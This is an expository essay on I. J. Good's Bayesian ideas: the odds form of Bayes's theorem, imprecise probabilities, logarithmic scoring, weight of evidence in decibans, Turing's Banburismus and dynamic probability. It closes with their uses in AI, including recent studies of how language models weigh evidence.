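# I. J. Good's Bayesian philosophy and its use in AI: weight of evidence, dynamic probability and Type II rationality

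## How Good judged probabilities

In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, which a reasoner revises by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1916–2009) spent more than half a century working out how someone with rough opinions and limited time could follow that rule. He studied how to put a number on a belief, how to weigh evidence, and how to decide when more thinking is no longer worth the effort. AI researchers later faced the same problems when they wanted programs to reason under uncertainty in a reasonable amount of time.

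Good trained at Cambridge as a pure mathematician and did no graduate work in statistics. On 27 May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, as an assistant to Alan Turing, whose section was attacking the German navy's Enigma cipher. In *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, Zabell (2023) recounts from declassified papers that Good took his Bayesian philosophy from Turing. Good drafted *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946, and Turing was among its first readers. When it was published in 1950, attacks by the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman had put Bayesian statistics almost entirely out of favour. Secrecy prevented Good from saying where his ideas came from. Bletchley staff, if asked, said they had "worked in the Foreign Office", and Good first spoke publicly about Bletchley in April 1976, still leaving out the codebreaking methods. He was a professor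 at Virginia Polytechnic Institute from 1967. AI readers mostly know him for his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".

### Kinds of probability, and odds

Good distinguished several kinds of probability. A physical probability is a property of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay within a year, and does not depend on what anyone believes. A subjective probability is a person's or machine's degree of belief, constrained by the axioms of probability (the probabilities of incompatible events add, none is negative, and a certainty has probability 1). A logical probability, or credibility, would be the one degree of belief that a given body of evidence justifies for everybody. John Maynard Keynes believed that credibilities exist. Frank Ramsey disagreed, and argued in *Truth and Probability* (1931) that Keynes's view implies that anyone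 whose degree of belief differs from the one justified by their evidence is wrong.

In a letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), Good recommended treating a subjective probability as an attempt to estimate a credibility, which he called "mentally healthy", but he left open whether credibilities exist. He likewise used physical probabilities as if they were real. In practice, he started from subjective probabilities, since those are what a reasoner has available.

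For calculation he preferred odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes's theorem becomes very simple in this form. Write it once for a hypothesis H and once for its negation, divide one line by the other, and the awkward term, the overall probability of the evidence E, cancels:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

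The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which multiplies the odds. If the odds of H start at 1 to 4 and the evidence is six times as probable when H is true as when it is false, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6. Turing's team used this method every day, apparently without anyone naming Bayes's theorem. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalled asking Turing one morning whether this was in fact the theorem they were using, and Turing answered, "I suppose so."

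### The black box

The formula needs starting odds, but few people can say whether they believe something to degree 0.31 or 0.34. They can often say that one thing is at least as probable as another, and Good built his theory on such comparisons. He pictured the axioms as a black box. The user puts in judgments, many of them only inequalities, and the box returns further inequalities that follow from them, which Good called discernments. If the user finds a contradiction, or an output too strange to accept, they have to change some judgment and repeat the process.

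Suppose that exactly one of three clerks, A, B and C, leaked a document. An investigator judges A at least as likely to be the culprit as B, and B at least as likely as C. These judgements contain no numbers, but because the three probabilities must sum to 1, A's is at least 1/3, B's is at most 1/2 and C's is at most 1/3. If the investigator also feels 40 per cent sure that it was C, at least one of the judgements must be revised, but the axioms do not determine which.

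Numbers can enter through comparison with an imaginary, perfectly shuffled pack of cards. Before any test, a doctor might think a disease at least as probable as drawing one named card from a pack of 100, and no more probable than drawing one of five named cards. That puts its probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The doctor also judges that the test comes out positive for 80 to 95 per cent of patients who have the disease and for 5 to 10 per cent of those who don't. Then for a patient who tests positive:

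- the lowest odds the judgments allow are (0.01/0.99) × (0.80/0.10), about 0.08, which is a probability of 7.5 per cent
- the highest are (0.05/0.95) × (0.95/0.05), exactly 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

If the doctor's gut feeling on the same evidence was 70 per cent, the judgments are inconsistent. To keep the 70 per cent, the doctor would have to raise the initial probability to at least 11 per cent or rate the test as more accurate. Otherwise, the doctor would have to give up the 70 per cent. Good wrote in the 1971 letter that the most such revision can aim for is a "consistency of mature judgments".

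An interval as wide as 7.5 to 50 per cent can still be useful, depending on the decision. Good judged decisions by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, leaving a sick one untreated does 20, and treating a sick one does none. Treatment then has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of disease is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The whole interval lies above that threshold, so the doctor can treat the patient without narrowing the interval further. If the untreated disease does only 4 units of harm, the threshold is 20 per cent, which falls inside the interval, and the doctor needs sharper judgments or another test.

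The American statistician Leonard J. Savage, the best-known advocate of subjective probability in the 1950s, did not use such intervals. He explained his position in a 1959 London lecture, printed at the start of *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues. He credited Good's 1950 book as a landmark in the revival of the subject, but his own idealized reasoner has one exact probability for every event, determined by betting. If 3 to 1 are the longest odds you would offer on an event, your probability for it is 0.75. Roughly, anyone who refuses every combination of bets that is sure to lose must have exactly one such set of probabilities.

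Savage knew that real people fall short of this, and answered with a comparison to prices. You would struggle to name the exact odds you would offer that a keg of nails meets its specification, but you would also struggle to name the exact price at which you would sell your car, and nobody concludes that prices are a useless idea. The comparison is a fair defence of using probabilities but a weaker defence of requiring them to be exact, because a car owner who cannot name a price can usually give a range, and Good's black box accepts ranges.

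Probability ranges require little new mathematics. In *The Measurement of Belief* (1974), Patrick Suppes observed that almost everyone in the Bayesian tradition admits some uneasiness about always supplying the next decimal place of a prior. He then derived a theory of upper and lower probabilities with only minor changes to the axioms of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian founder of the betting approach. The main drawbacks of ranges are that they at least double the arithmetic and that somebody still has to pick exact numbers for the ends of each interval. For simplicity, Good often worked with a single figure, but he held that the judgment behind it was only an inequality.

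### Imaginary results

Good's theory included axioms, rules for applying them, and "suggestions", an open-ended stock of tricks for getting judgments out of oneself or others. One suggestion, the device of imaginary results, is most useful for very small probabilities, where introspection is almost no help.

Asked how probable it is that a coin in their pocket has two heads, most people can say only "very improbable". They can get a number by imagining that they toss the coin and see only heads, then judging how many tosses would make a double-headed coin and an ordinary one seem equally likely. If the answer is 20, their current odds on a double-headed coin are 1 to 1,048,576, or about one in a million. This is because a double-headed coin is certain to give 20 heads, while a fair coin does so with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the run would multiply the odds by 1,048,576 and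 make them even.

The device is valid because Bayes's theorem relates the starting odds, the Bayes factor and the final odds, so any two of them determine the third, whatever order a person thinks of them in. It helps because people are better at judging when they are evenly torn than at judging odds of one in a million.

The method is still imprecise. Someone who wavers between 15 and 25 tosses has starting odds somewhere between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 34 million. That thousandfold range is still much more informative than "very improbable", and it can be used as input to the black box without being narrowed. The arithmetic also assumes that the coin is either fair or double-headed. Someone who would by then suspect the tosser of controlling how the coin lands has a third hypothesis to consider. And a person's reaction to 20 imagined heads is only a prediction of how they would react to 20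 real ones.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes later set the device as a textbook exercise. *I need help*, a forum post by a reader working through it, lists the exercise's propositions, including that Julius Caesar really existed and that owls can see in total darkness. These are harder than the coin example, where everyone agrees how probable the imagined evidence would be under each hypothesis. For Caesar, you would have to invent a document or an inscription and then judge how probable it would be if later writers had made him up, so part of the difficulty moves from choosing the prior to estimating the Bayes factor.

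One can also run the device forwards to test someone else's prior. Harold Jeffreys, whose *Theory of Probability* (1939) was the leading Bayesian treatise before Good's book, nearly always gave a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/2. Good told Banks he thought Jeffreys did this for political reasons, so to speak, because he did not want to look subjective. If you start with a probability of 1/2 that the pocket coin has two heads, four heads in a row would leave you 94 per cent sure that it does. Jeffreys was writing about scientific hypotheses, not coins, but the example shows how strong an assumption a "neutral" prior can be.

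How much such differences matter depends on how much evidence is coming. If one person starts with a probability of one in a million that a coin is double-headed and another starts at one in a hundred million, then after 40 heads in a row their odds in favour are about a million to one and eleven thousand to one, and for most purposes they agree. Savage answered the complaint that science must be objective by saying that what objectivity we have comes from opinions converging as evidence accumulates. He added that the convergence is not uniform. In the coin example, somebody who started at one in a trillion would only just have reached even odds after the same 40 heads.

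### 46,656 kinds of Bayesian

In a 1971 letter, Good replied to both critics and defenders of "the Bayesian position," who often argued as though there were only one. He counted as a Bayesian anyone who thinks it is usually meaningful to talk about the probability of a hypothesis and who makes some attempt to keep their judgments consistent. This excluded Richard von Mises, who would apply Bayes's theorem only where the prior was a physical probability based on a large sample. Good then listed eleven questions, or facets, on which Bayesians differ. Four have two possible answers, six have three, and one has four, which gives 2⁴ × 3⁶ × 4 = 46,656 possible positions.

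Good gave his own position as "abcbcbccaca", one letter per facet.

| Facet | Answers on offer | Good's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type II rationality | 2 | a: consciously maximizes expected utility after allowing for the cost of thinking |
| Kinds of judgment | 2 | b: accepts all kinds, whether about probabilities, utilities or combinations of them |
| Precision | 3 | c: treats judgments as inequalities, but often assumes exact figures for simplicity |
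| Extremeness | 3 | b: uses non-Bayesian methods so long as he sees no conflict with the axioms |
| Utilities | 3 | c: brings them in separately from probabilities |
| Quasi-utilities | 3 | b: openly uses convenient substitutes for utility, such as amount of information |
| Physical probabilities | 3 | c: uses them as if they exist, without commitment |
| Intuitive probability | 4 | c: regards subjective probabilities as estimates of credibilities, which may not exist |
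| Device of imaginary results | 2 | a: uses it explicitly |
| Axioms | 3 | c: uses Kolmogorov's axiom about infinite collections of events when convenient, and thinks it barely relevant to applied statistics |
| Probability "types" | 2 | a: lets a prior have parameters with probability distributions of their own |

The count is partly a joke. Good pointed out that it exceeded the number of professional statisticians, so some categories had to be empty, and that he had divided continuous differences into steps to get a finite number. He could place Thomas Bayes on only five of the eleven facets.

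The serious use of the list is to get critics to specify which kind of Bayesian they are criticizing. The objection that nobody has exact prior probabilities counts against Savage's position on precision but not Good's. The objection that Bayesians would throw out every significance test applies to people who recommend Bayesian procedures for all applications, which Good did not. Defenders have to be equally careful, because a proof that a consistent bettor must have exact probabilities does not support a Bayesian who works with ranges.

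This defence has limits. All 46,656 varieties of Bayesian believe that hypotheses can usually have probabilities, and a strict frequentist, who allows probabilities only for repeatable events, rejects them all. A less strict critic might say that a position with so many versions is hard to pin down, because two Bayesians can draw different conclusions from the same data and both still count as good Bayesians. To that critic, it matters a good deal whether any test besides consistency can show that a person's probabilities are bad.

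### Keeping score

A forecaster who announces a 90 per cent chance of rain and a 10 per cent chance of no rain every morning is consistent, but checking the accuracy of those figures means comparing them with the weather. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, Good suggested encouraging accurate estimates by scoring forecasters. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

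The logarithm is there to make honesty pay. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster reports q. The average score, in natural logarithms, is

$$0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

An honest report of 0.7 scores −0.611 on average. A report of 0.9 scores −0.765, which is worse than the −0.693 from always reporting 0.5. No report scores better on average than the honest one. The slope of the average score at a report of q is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1−q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, and the average score is lower on both sides of that point.

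A more obvious scheme, which scores the probability given to the actual outcome without taking its logarithm, fails this test. An honest report of 0.7 would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 would average 0.7, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports 1 receives an infinite penalty the first time the day stays dry. Some people find that excessive, but it matches the odds form of Bayes's theorem, in which no finite Bayes factor can raise starting odds of zero.

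To use the score to set a consultant's fee, one can add ln 2 to every result, so that reporting a probability of 0.5 earns nothing. The honest consultant then earns an average of 0.082 a day, while the one who says 0.9 loses an average of 0.071.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed another score that rewards honesty, based on squared errors, in 1950. Good's logarithmic score is convenient because, if a forecaster updates after each event, the scores for a sequence add up to the logarithm of the probability he or she gave to the whole sequence. It takes a long run of forecasts to tell skill from luck, and comparisons are fair only between people who forecast the same events. The score also comes too late to help with a judgment about something that happens once, so for those judgments the forecaster still has to rely on the black box.

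Developers of large language models use the same quantity with the sign reversed. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. For the rain forecasts, the honest forecast has a perplexity of 1.84, a coin-toss guess has 2, and the overconfident forecast of 0.9 has 2.15.

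Good's score and the training loss are mathematically identical, but that alone does not show that anyone in machine learning took the idea from Good. Information theory is a more likely link. Good noted a connection with it in the summary of his paper, and engineers usually use it to explain why a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety limits on AI capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

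## How to weigh evidence

The Bayes factor multiplies the odds, so someone with twenty clues has twenty multiplications to do. Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes's theorem turns them into additions:

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} + \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last term is the weight of evidence for H. It is positive if E favours H, negative if E counts against H, and zero if E is equally probable whether or not H is true. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), Good compared such weights to those in the scales of Themis, the Greek goddess of justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative in the other.

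Weight of evidence in decibans, Turing's unit, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person can perceive, as the decibel is for loudness. One deciban in favour of a hypothesis raises its probability from 50 per cent to 55.7 per cent.

| Weight of evidence | Bayes factor | Probability, if it started at 50% | Probability, if it started at 1 in 336 |
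|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deciban | 1.26 | 55.7% | 0.4% |
| 3 decibans | 2 | 67% | 0.6% |
| 10 decibans | 10 | 91% | 2.9% |
| 20 decibans | 100 | 99% | 23% |
| 30 decibans | 1,000 | 99.9% | 75% |

The last column comes from the German navy's Enigma machine, which took three wheels, in order, from a set of eight. That gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible wheel orders. Suppose all of them are equally likely. The odds on any one order are then 1 to 335, or about −25.3 decibans. Suppose also that each independent clue doubles the odds on the right order, which adds 3.01 decibans. Four clues raise its probability to 4.6 per cent, nine take it past even odds to 60 per cent, and sixteen take it past 99 per cent.

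Both probabilities in the Bayes factor matter. Suppose a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time names one suspect out of a hundred. If the witness's mistakes fall evenly on the innocent, the Bayes factor for the named suspect against any one of the others is 891, or 29.5 decibans. If the witness always names this suspect when wrong, the factor is only 9, or 9.5 decibans. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that splits such a weight into the log-odds that the source is right and a term for how surprising its answer would be as a mistake.

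### When weights may simply be added

One rule for combining two pieces of evidence always holds:

$$W(H : E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = W(H : E_1) + W(H : E_2 \mid E_1)$$

Good read the colon as "provided by" and the vertical stroke as "given". The rule requires you to weigh the second piece of evidence in the light of the first. You can weigh each piece separately and add the results if the two are independent both given H and given that H is false. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (2003), Good suggested motive, opportunity and ability as roughly independent pieces of evidence in a criminal trial.

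Good also gave a case in which the probability depends heavily on what is taken as given. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz had argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband battered his wife, because few batterers go on to murder their wives. But in a murder trial, the wife is known to have been murdered. Good combined that fact with Dershowitz's statistics and got odds of about 10 to 1, before considering any other evidence, that a husband who battered his wife about once a year was the killer.

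People who ignore dependence count the same evidence twice. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) faces this problem because it combines many indicators of consciousness. It recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. The second copy will carry the story whether or not it is true, so its weight, given the first copy, is zero. Suppose the story has a weight of 10 decibans and the man starts at odds of 1 to 10 that it is true. One copy brings him to even odds. If he buys three copies and counts 10 decibans for each, he will be 99 per cent sure.

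Two newspapers that rely on the same wire report are worth more than one source but less than two independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites a standard formula for correlated sources. If the errors of k sources are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, the sources are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.67. If all five agree, and each alone would provide 6 decibans, together they provide 10 decibans, a Bayes factor of 10. Adding their weights would overstate the evidence at 30 decibans, a factor of 1,000, and counting them as one source would understate it at 6.

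Dependence can also make evidence stronger than the sum of its parts, as it did in the work for which Turing invented the deciban.

### Banburismus

The Bombe, Bletchley's machine for testing Enigma settings, took about 20 minutes to test each wheel order, so one machine would have taken 112 hours to try all 336. Banburismus was a pencil-and-paper method that could, with luck, identify the right-hand wheel, leaving 42 orders, or 14 hours of work. As Zabell recounts, Turing had invented it by early 1940, and it was the basic attack on naval Enigma from the summer of 1941 until September 1943, when there were enough powerful Bombes to do without it.

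The right-hand wheel moved one step with each letter. Once per turn it also pushed the middle wheel forward, at a point that differed among wheels 1 to 5. Suppose one message started at setting AAA and another at AAH. Seven letters into the first message, the right-hand wheel had reached H. If the right-hand wheel was wheel 2, which pushes its neighbour between E and F, the machine was now at ABH. If it was wheel 1, 3, 4 or 5, the machine was at AAH, and from there it enciphered as the second machine had from its start. The codebreakers called two stretches of text enciphered from the same setting "in depth". So whether the messages were in depth from that point was evidence about which wheel was on the right.

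To find out, they slid one message along the other and counted the places where the letters matched. Letters match about 1 time in 17 when naval messages are in depth and 1 time in 26 by chance, so each match is worth 1.85 decibans in favour of depth and each mismatch 0.09 against. Messages could be at most 200 letters long, and even an overlap of that length would yield only about 4 decibans on average if the messages were in depth. The analysts had up to 50 alignments to try for each pair. If exactly one of them was right, each started at about −17 decibans.

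Turing got more evidence from the same letters by scoring runs of matches. German messages repeat whole words, so three matches in a row are much more common between messages in depth than the 1 in 4,913 expected if matches were independent. Adding three single-letter scores would therefore have understated the evidence from a run of three.

The staff entered the scores on sheets printed in Banbury, which gave the method its name. Good explained in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* (1965) that Turing saw how to use such scores sequentially. You keep a running total, accept the hypothesis if the total reaches an upper threshold, reject it if the total falls below a lower one, and otherwise look at more evidence. A few strong clues can settle a case early. Abraham Wald and George Barnard invented this kind of test independently, and Wald took the theory much further.

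The entries were in decibans to one decimal place. Good proposed using whole numbers of half-decibans instead, after calculating that the rounding would lose little evidence. According to Zabell, this halved the time Banburismus took. In 1953 Good published another wartime method, for estimating the frequency of rare items, which became the Good–Turing estimator.

### How often evidence misleads

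*A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) reports that Turing used the expected weight of evidence to judge whether Banburismus would be worthwhile before the staff put in all this work. A die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time gives a simpler example. Each six provides 3.01 decibans of evidence for "loaded", and every other result provides 0.97 decibans against it. If the die is loaded, the average is 0.36 decibans a throw, so collecting 20 decibans should take about 56 throws.

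Turing proved that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative. He also noticed that the expected Bayes factor for a false hypothesis is exactly 1. If the die is fair, the average factor for "loaded" is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1, while the average weight is −0.31 decibans. Most experiments therefore count against a false hypothesis, but a few must favour it strongly enough to keep the average factor at 1.

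How often does that happen? Many small independent clues add up to a total weight x that is approximately normal. Work in natural logarithms, and suppose that when H is true, x has mean μ and variance σ². The weight x contains everything the evidence has to tell about H, so the probability density of x under H must be eˣ times its density when H is false. Multiplying a normal density by e⁻ˣ leaves the variance alone, moves the mean to μ − σ², and rescales the whole curve by exp(σ²/2 − μ). The area under a probability density has to be 1, so that scaling factor must also be 1, and

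$$\sigma^2 = 2\mu$$

When H is false, the mean is −μ. In decibans, the standard deviation is about three times the square root of the mean.

When an experiment's expected weight of evidence is 20 decibans, the standard deviation is about 13 decibans, and the evidence points the wrong way about 6 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 1 per cent takes an expected weight of about 47 decibans. By contrast, if you start from even odds and have actually obtained 20 decibans, the chance of error is 1 per cent. Good called the theorem behind this very wide spread "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics", and pointed out that a false alarm could start a war.

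### Hypotheses with several parts

"The die is fair" fixes the probability of every result. "The die is loaded" does not, because there are many ways to load a die. For a composite hypothesis of this kind, made up of mutually exclusive parts H₁, H₂ and so on, Good proved a general theorem from a special case that Turing had noticed:

$$F(H : E) = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

Here fᵢ is the Bayes factor for part i against the negation of H, and pᵢ is the probability of that part if H is true. Suppose two thirds of a network's messages are of one kind and one third of another, and a score has a Bayes factor of 9 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The overall factor is the weighted average of these two factors, which is 6.1, or 7.9 decibans. Averaging the decibans instead would incorrectly give 4.6.

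The theorem also exposes a weakness, because the weight of evidence depends on the proportions. If you swap the two proportions, the same score is worth only 5.1 decibans. Hut 8, Turing's section, could estimate such proportions from past traffic, but scientists often have to guess them. The statistician Herman Rubin objected that the probability of the evidence under a composite hypothesis is not well defined. Good conceded this for non-Bayesian statistics and replied that a Bayesian who uses exact probabilities assumes this probability has a value. This is a fair answer, but two people who agree on every fᵢ can still disagree about the weight of the evidence if they assume different proportions.

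A significance test can reject a hypothesis that the evidence supports. Good imagined an urn that holds 100 black and white balls, from which a gambler draws 90,000 times, replacing the ball each time, and gets 45,300 blacks. If half the balls are black, a result at least this far from half has a probability of 4.55 per cent, so a conventional test at the 5 per cent level rejects that hypothesis. Yet the evidence favours 50 black balls over 51, the closest alternative, by more than 400 to 1, or 26 decibans, and every other alternative fits worse. However you distribute probability among the alternatives, the weighted average of their likelihoods cannot exceed the highest one, so the result supports 50 black balls by at least 26 decibans.

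### Corroboration, belief and action

Good thought that weight of evidence was the right measure of how far evidence corroborates a hypothesis. He argued that the measure should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and that together with the initial probability it should determine the final one. If the measure must also be additive, it has to be the logarithm of the Bayes factor, apart from the choice of unit. The philosopher Paul Horwich had suggested using the rise in probability instead, which treats going from 50 to 75 per cent the same as going from 75 per cent to certainty. Measured by weight of evidence, the first change takes 4.8 decibans, and no finite weight is enough for the second.

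Good kept utilities out of his measure of weight of evidence. When people talk about the weight of the evidence against a defendant, they don't include the harm of a wrongful conviction. That harm affects how high the final odds must be before a jury convicts. Good treated expected weight of evidence as a quasi-utility for choosing experiments, but it is an imperfect guide because two experiments can have the same expected weight even though one may be much more likely to mislead.

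The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld doubted that weight of evidence could tell anyone what to believe. In his example, two coins are rigged to show opposite faces 90 per cent of the time, two heads 5 per cent and two tails 5 per cent. The first coin lands heads. That is evidence for "both are heads", which rises from 5 to 10 per cent, and against "the second is heads", which falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Yet once the first coin is known to be heads, the two hypotheses are equivalent. Good replied that they were not equivalent beforehand and that their final odds agree, as they should. He was right, but the example shows that weight of evidence measures a change of opinion, and that deciding what to believe requires the final odds.

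Seidenfeld also brought up Keynes, who in 1921 had used "weight" for the amount of evidence, regardless of which side it supports. Good found this "crummy" and compared it to weighing the paper the evidence is printed on. He said anyone who insisted on a number could add up the weights of all the pieces and ignore the signs. That doesn't work, because the total depends on how you divide the evidence. A clue that doubles the odds and one that halves them add up to about 6 decibans if you count them separately, but to zero if you treat them as one clue.

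Keynes had a point, though, because log-odds don't show how far new evidence would move a probability. If you have no idea how biased a coin is and treat every possible bias as equally likely, your probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and one more head raises it to 0.6. After 20 heads in 40 tosses it is again 0.5, but another head raises it only to 0.51. The log-odds are zero both after two tosses and after 40.

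### Who had the idea first

Good credited Turing generously, and some statisticians now name Turing as a co-inventor of the Bayes factor. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers disputes this in *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* on Bayesian Spectacles. For two simple hypotheses, the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, which Johann Lambert used in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote about the "weight of evidence" in 1878 and came close to the modern definition. Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys published the formula in 1921, and Jeffreys built tests of composite hypotheses on it in the 1930s.

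Wagenmakers's further claim that Turing never used a "real" Bayes factor, one that averages over the parts of a composite hypothesis, seems too strong. Good wrote that the wartime hypotheses were mainly simple but "this was not always so", and that the weighted-average theorem was sometimes relevant. Turing has a clearer claim to the unit and to the sequential use, though he shares credit for the sequential use with Wald and Barnard.

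### Weight of evidence in AI

Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge, two founders of AI research, independently arrived at the same definition in "Learning in Random Nets" (1961). It suits a machine well because a unit can apply Bayes's theorem by adding up one number for each feature it detects and comparing the total with a threshold, as long as the features are independent given each hypothesis.

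MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used "certainty factors" between −1 and 1, which its designers offered as an alternative to probabilities. It combined two favourable factors x and y into x + y − xy. In 1986 David Heckerman showed that certainty factors can be read as Bayes factors on a different scale, where a favourable Bayes factor F becomes 1 − 1/F. For example, certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 0.8. The corresponding Bayes factors are 2 and 2.5, and their product, 5, converts back to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. On this reading, MYCIN's rule amounted to adding weights of evidence, and it carried the same risk of double counting when symptoms were related.

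David Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used Good's definition and notation for weight of evidence in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) to explain the outputs of classifiers. Their method narrows the possible answers in stages and reports how strongly the input supports each step. To explain why a program labelled a photograph "owl", it might first weigh the evidence for a bird against everything else, and then for an owl against other birds.

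In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) used the measure to test two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. They applied both to a model's survival predictions for 50 *Titanic* passengers and checked whether the methods picked out sex and ticket class, the two features historians consider most important. LIME's weight was infinite for 27 passengers and positive but finite for the other 23. SHAP's was plus infinity for 23 and minus infinity for 27.

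Readers should be cautious about those infinities. Conti and colleagues estimate the final probability of a list of features by how often repeated runs produce it, so a method that always gives the same answer gets an infinite weight, even if the answer is wrong. They also assume a starting probability, which is 1/4 for a list of two features. If 40 of 50 runs produce the list, its weight is 10.8 decibans, but it would be 6 with a starting probability of 1/2. Good's measure does not depend on the starting probability, so these figures are better read as scores for consistency.

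*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's 1950 book and measures in decibans how language models weigh evidence. The researchers built 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data, for example that a certain drug makes a gene more active in a certain line of cancer cells. A model reads up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time, and gives a probability for the hypothesis after each. The change in log-odds after each result is the weight the model gave it. The researchers compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true.

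Every model updated too strongly on the evidence. On a scale where 1 means that updates are the right size and lower values mean that they are too large, the open model Qwen3 scored 0.13 when answering without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too big. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but the best score, 0.89, came from a version of Qwen3 that the team had trained with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Another trained version made the most accurate forecasts overall but scored only 0.41, so a forecaster can evidently do well on average while misjudging individual pieces of evidence.

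The team also checked whether weights add by showing models one supporting and one refuting result, separately and together. For untrained Qwen3, the joint weight differed from the sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds. Training reduced the gap to less than 1 deciban in the two versions that state their probabilities in words. Some gap is legitimate if the two results are not independent, but the improvement suggests that most of the original gap was error. The team then used a trained model to choose experiments by expected information, much as Turing had judged Banburismus. Its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a model that was simply asked to pick.

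Keynes's kind of weight can be measured too. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses ("a record contains so many heads and so many tails"). They then added 16 new tosses and used the change in the models' estimates to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence counted as. The right answer is 64 in both cases. The list counted as 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question, and the summary as 9 to 151. Models with 397 billion parameters were no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

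When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. They then gave the evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether it came as a list or a summary. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. The difference matters because AI agents often replace long records with summaries to save space. Li and colleagues point out that no constant correction would fix the weighting, because some models give the summary too much weight and others too little.

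## How to decide when to stop thinking

The axioms of probability don't allow uncertainty about arithmetic. If H logically implies E, then P(E | H) must be 1, however long the proof. For example, the definition of π determines whether a particular digit is a 7, so the probability that it is must be 1 or 0, even if you haven't worked that digit out. If you bet on it at a probability of 0.1, you violate the axioms, just as you would by giving rain and no rain 60 per cent each. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Someone who met it would gain nothing by thinking, because they would already believe every conclusion they could reach.

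### Probabilities that change with thought

Good fixed this by adding a time to the probability, writing P_t(E | H), and requiring it to be 1 only if the reasoner has seen by time t that H implies E. He called this a dynamic probability because calculation or thought can change it without new observations. Until you compute the digit, your probability that it is 7 can be 0.1, and afterwards it is 1 or 0. The axioms still apply to the implications you have seen. For example, you know that the digit has ten possible values, so your ten probabilities must sum to 1.

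The repair also lets a calculation count as evidence for a mathematical claim, which is impossible under the ordinary axioms. In 1968 Good and Robert Churchhouse used a computer to study the Möbius sequence, a string of 1s, 0s and −1s that depends on how each whole number factorizes. The sequence behaved much like a random one, and they offered this as a reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Under the ordinary axioms, the hypothesis already had a probability of 1 or 0, so the calculation could not change it. Under Good's, the calculation might have raised a mathematician's probability from 80 to 90 per cent, a weight of evidence of 3.5 decibans. The hypothesis was proved only in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer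 checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

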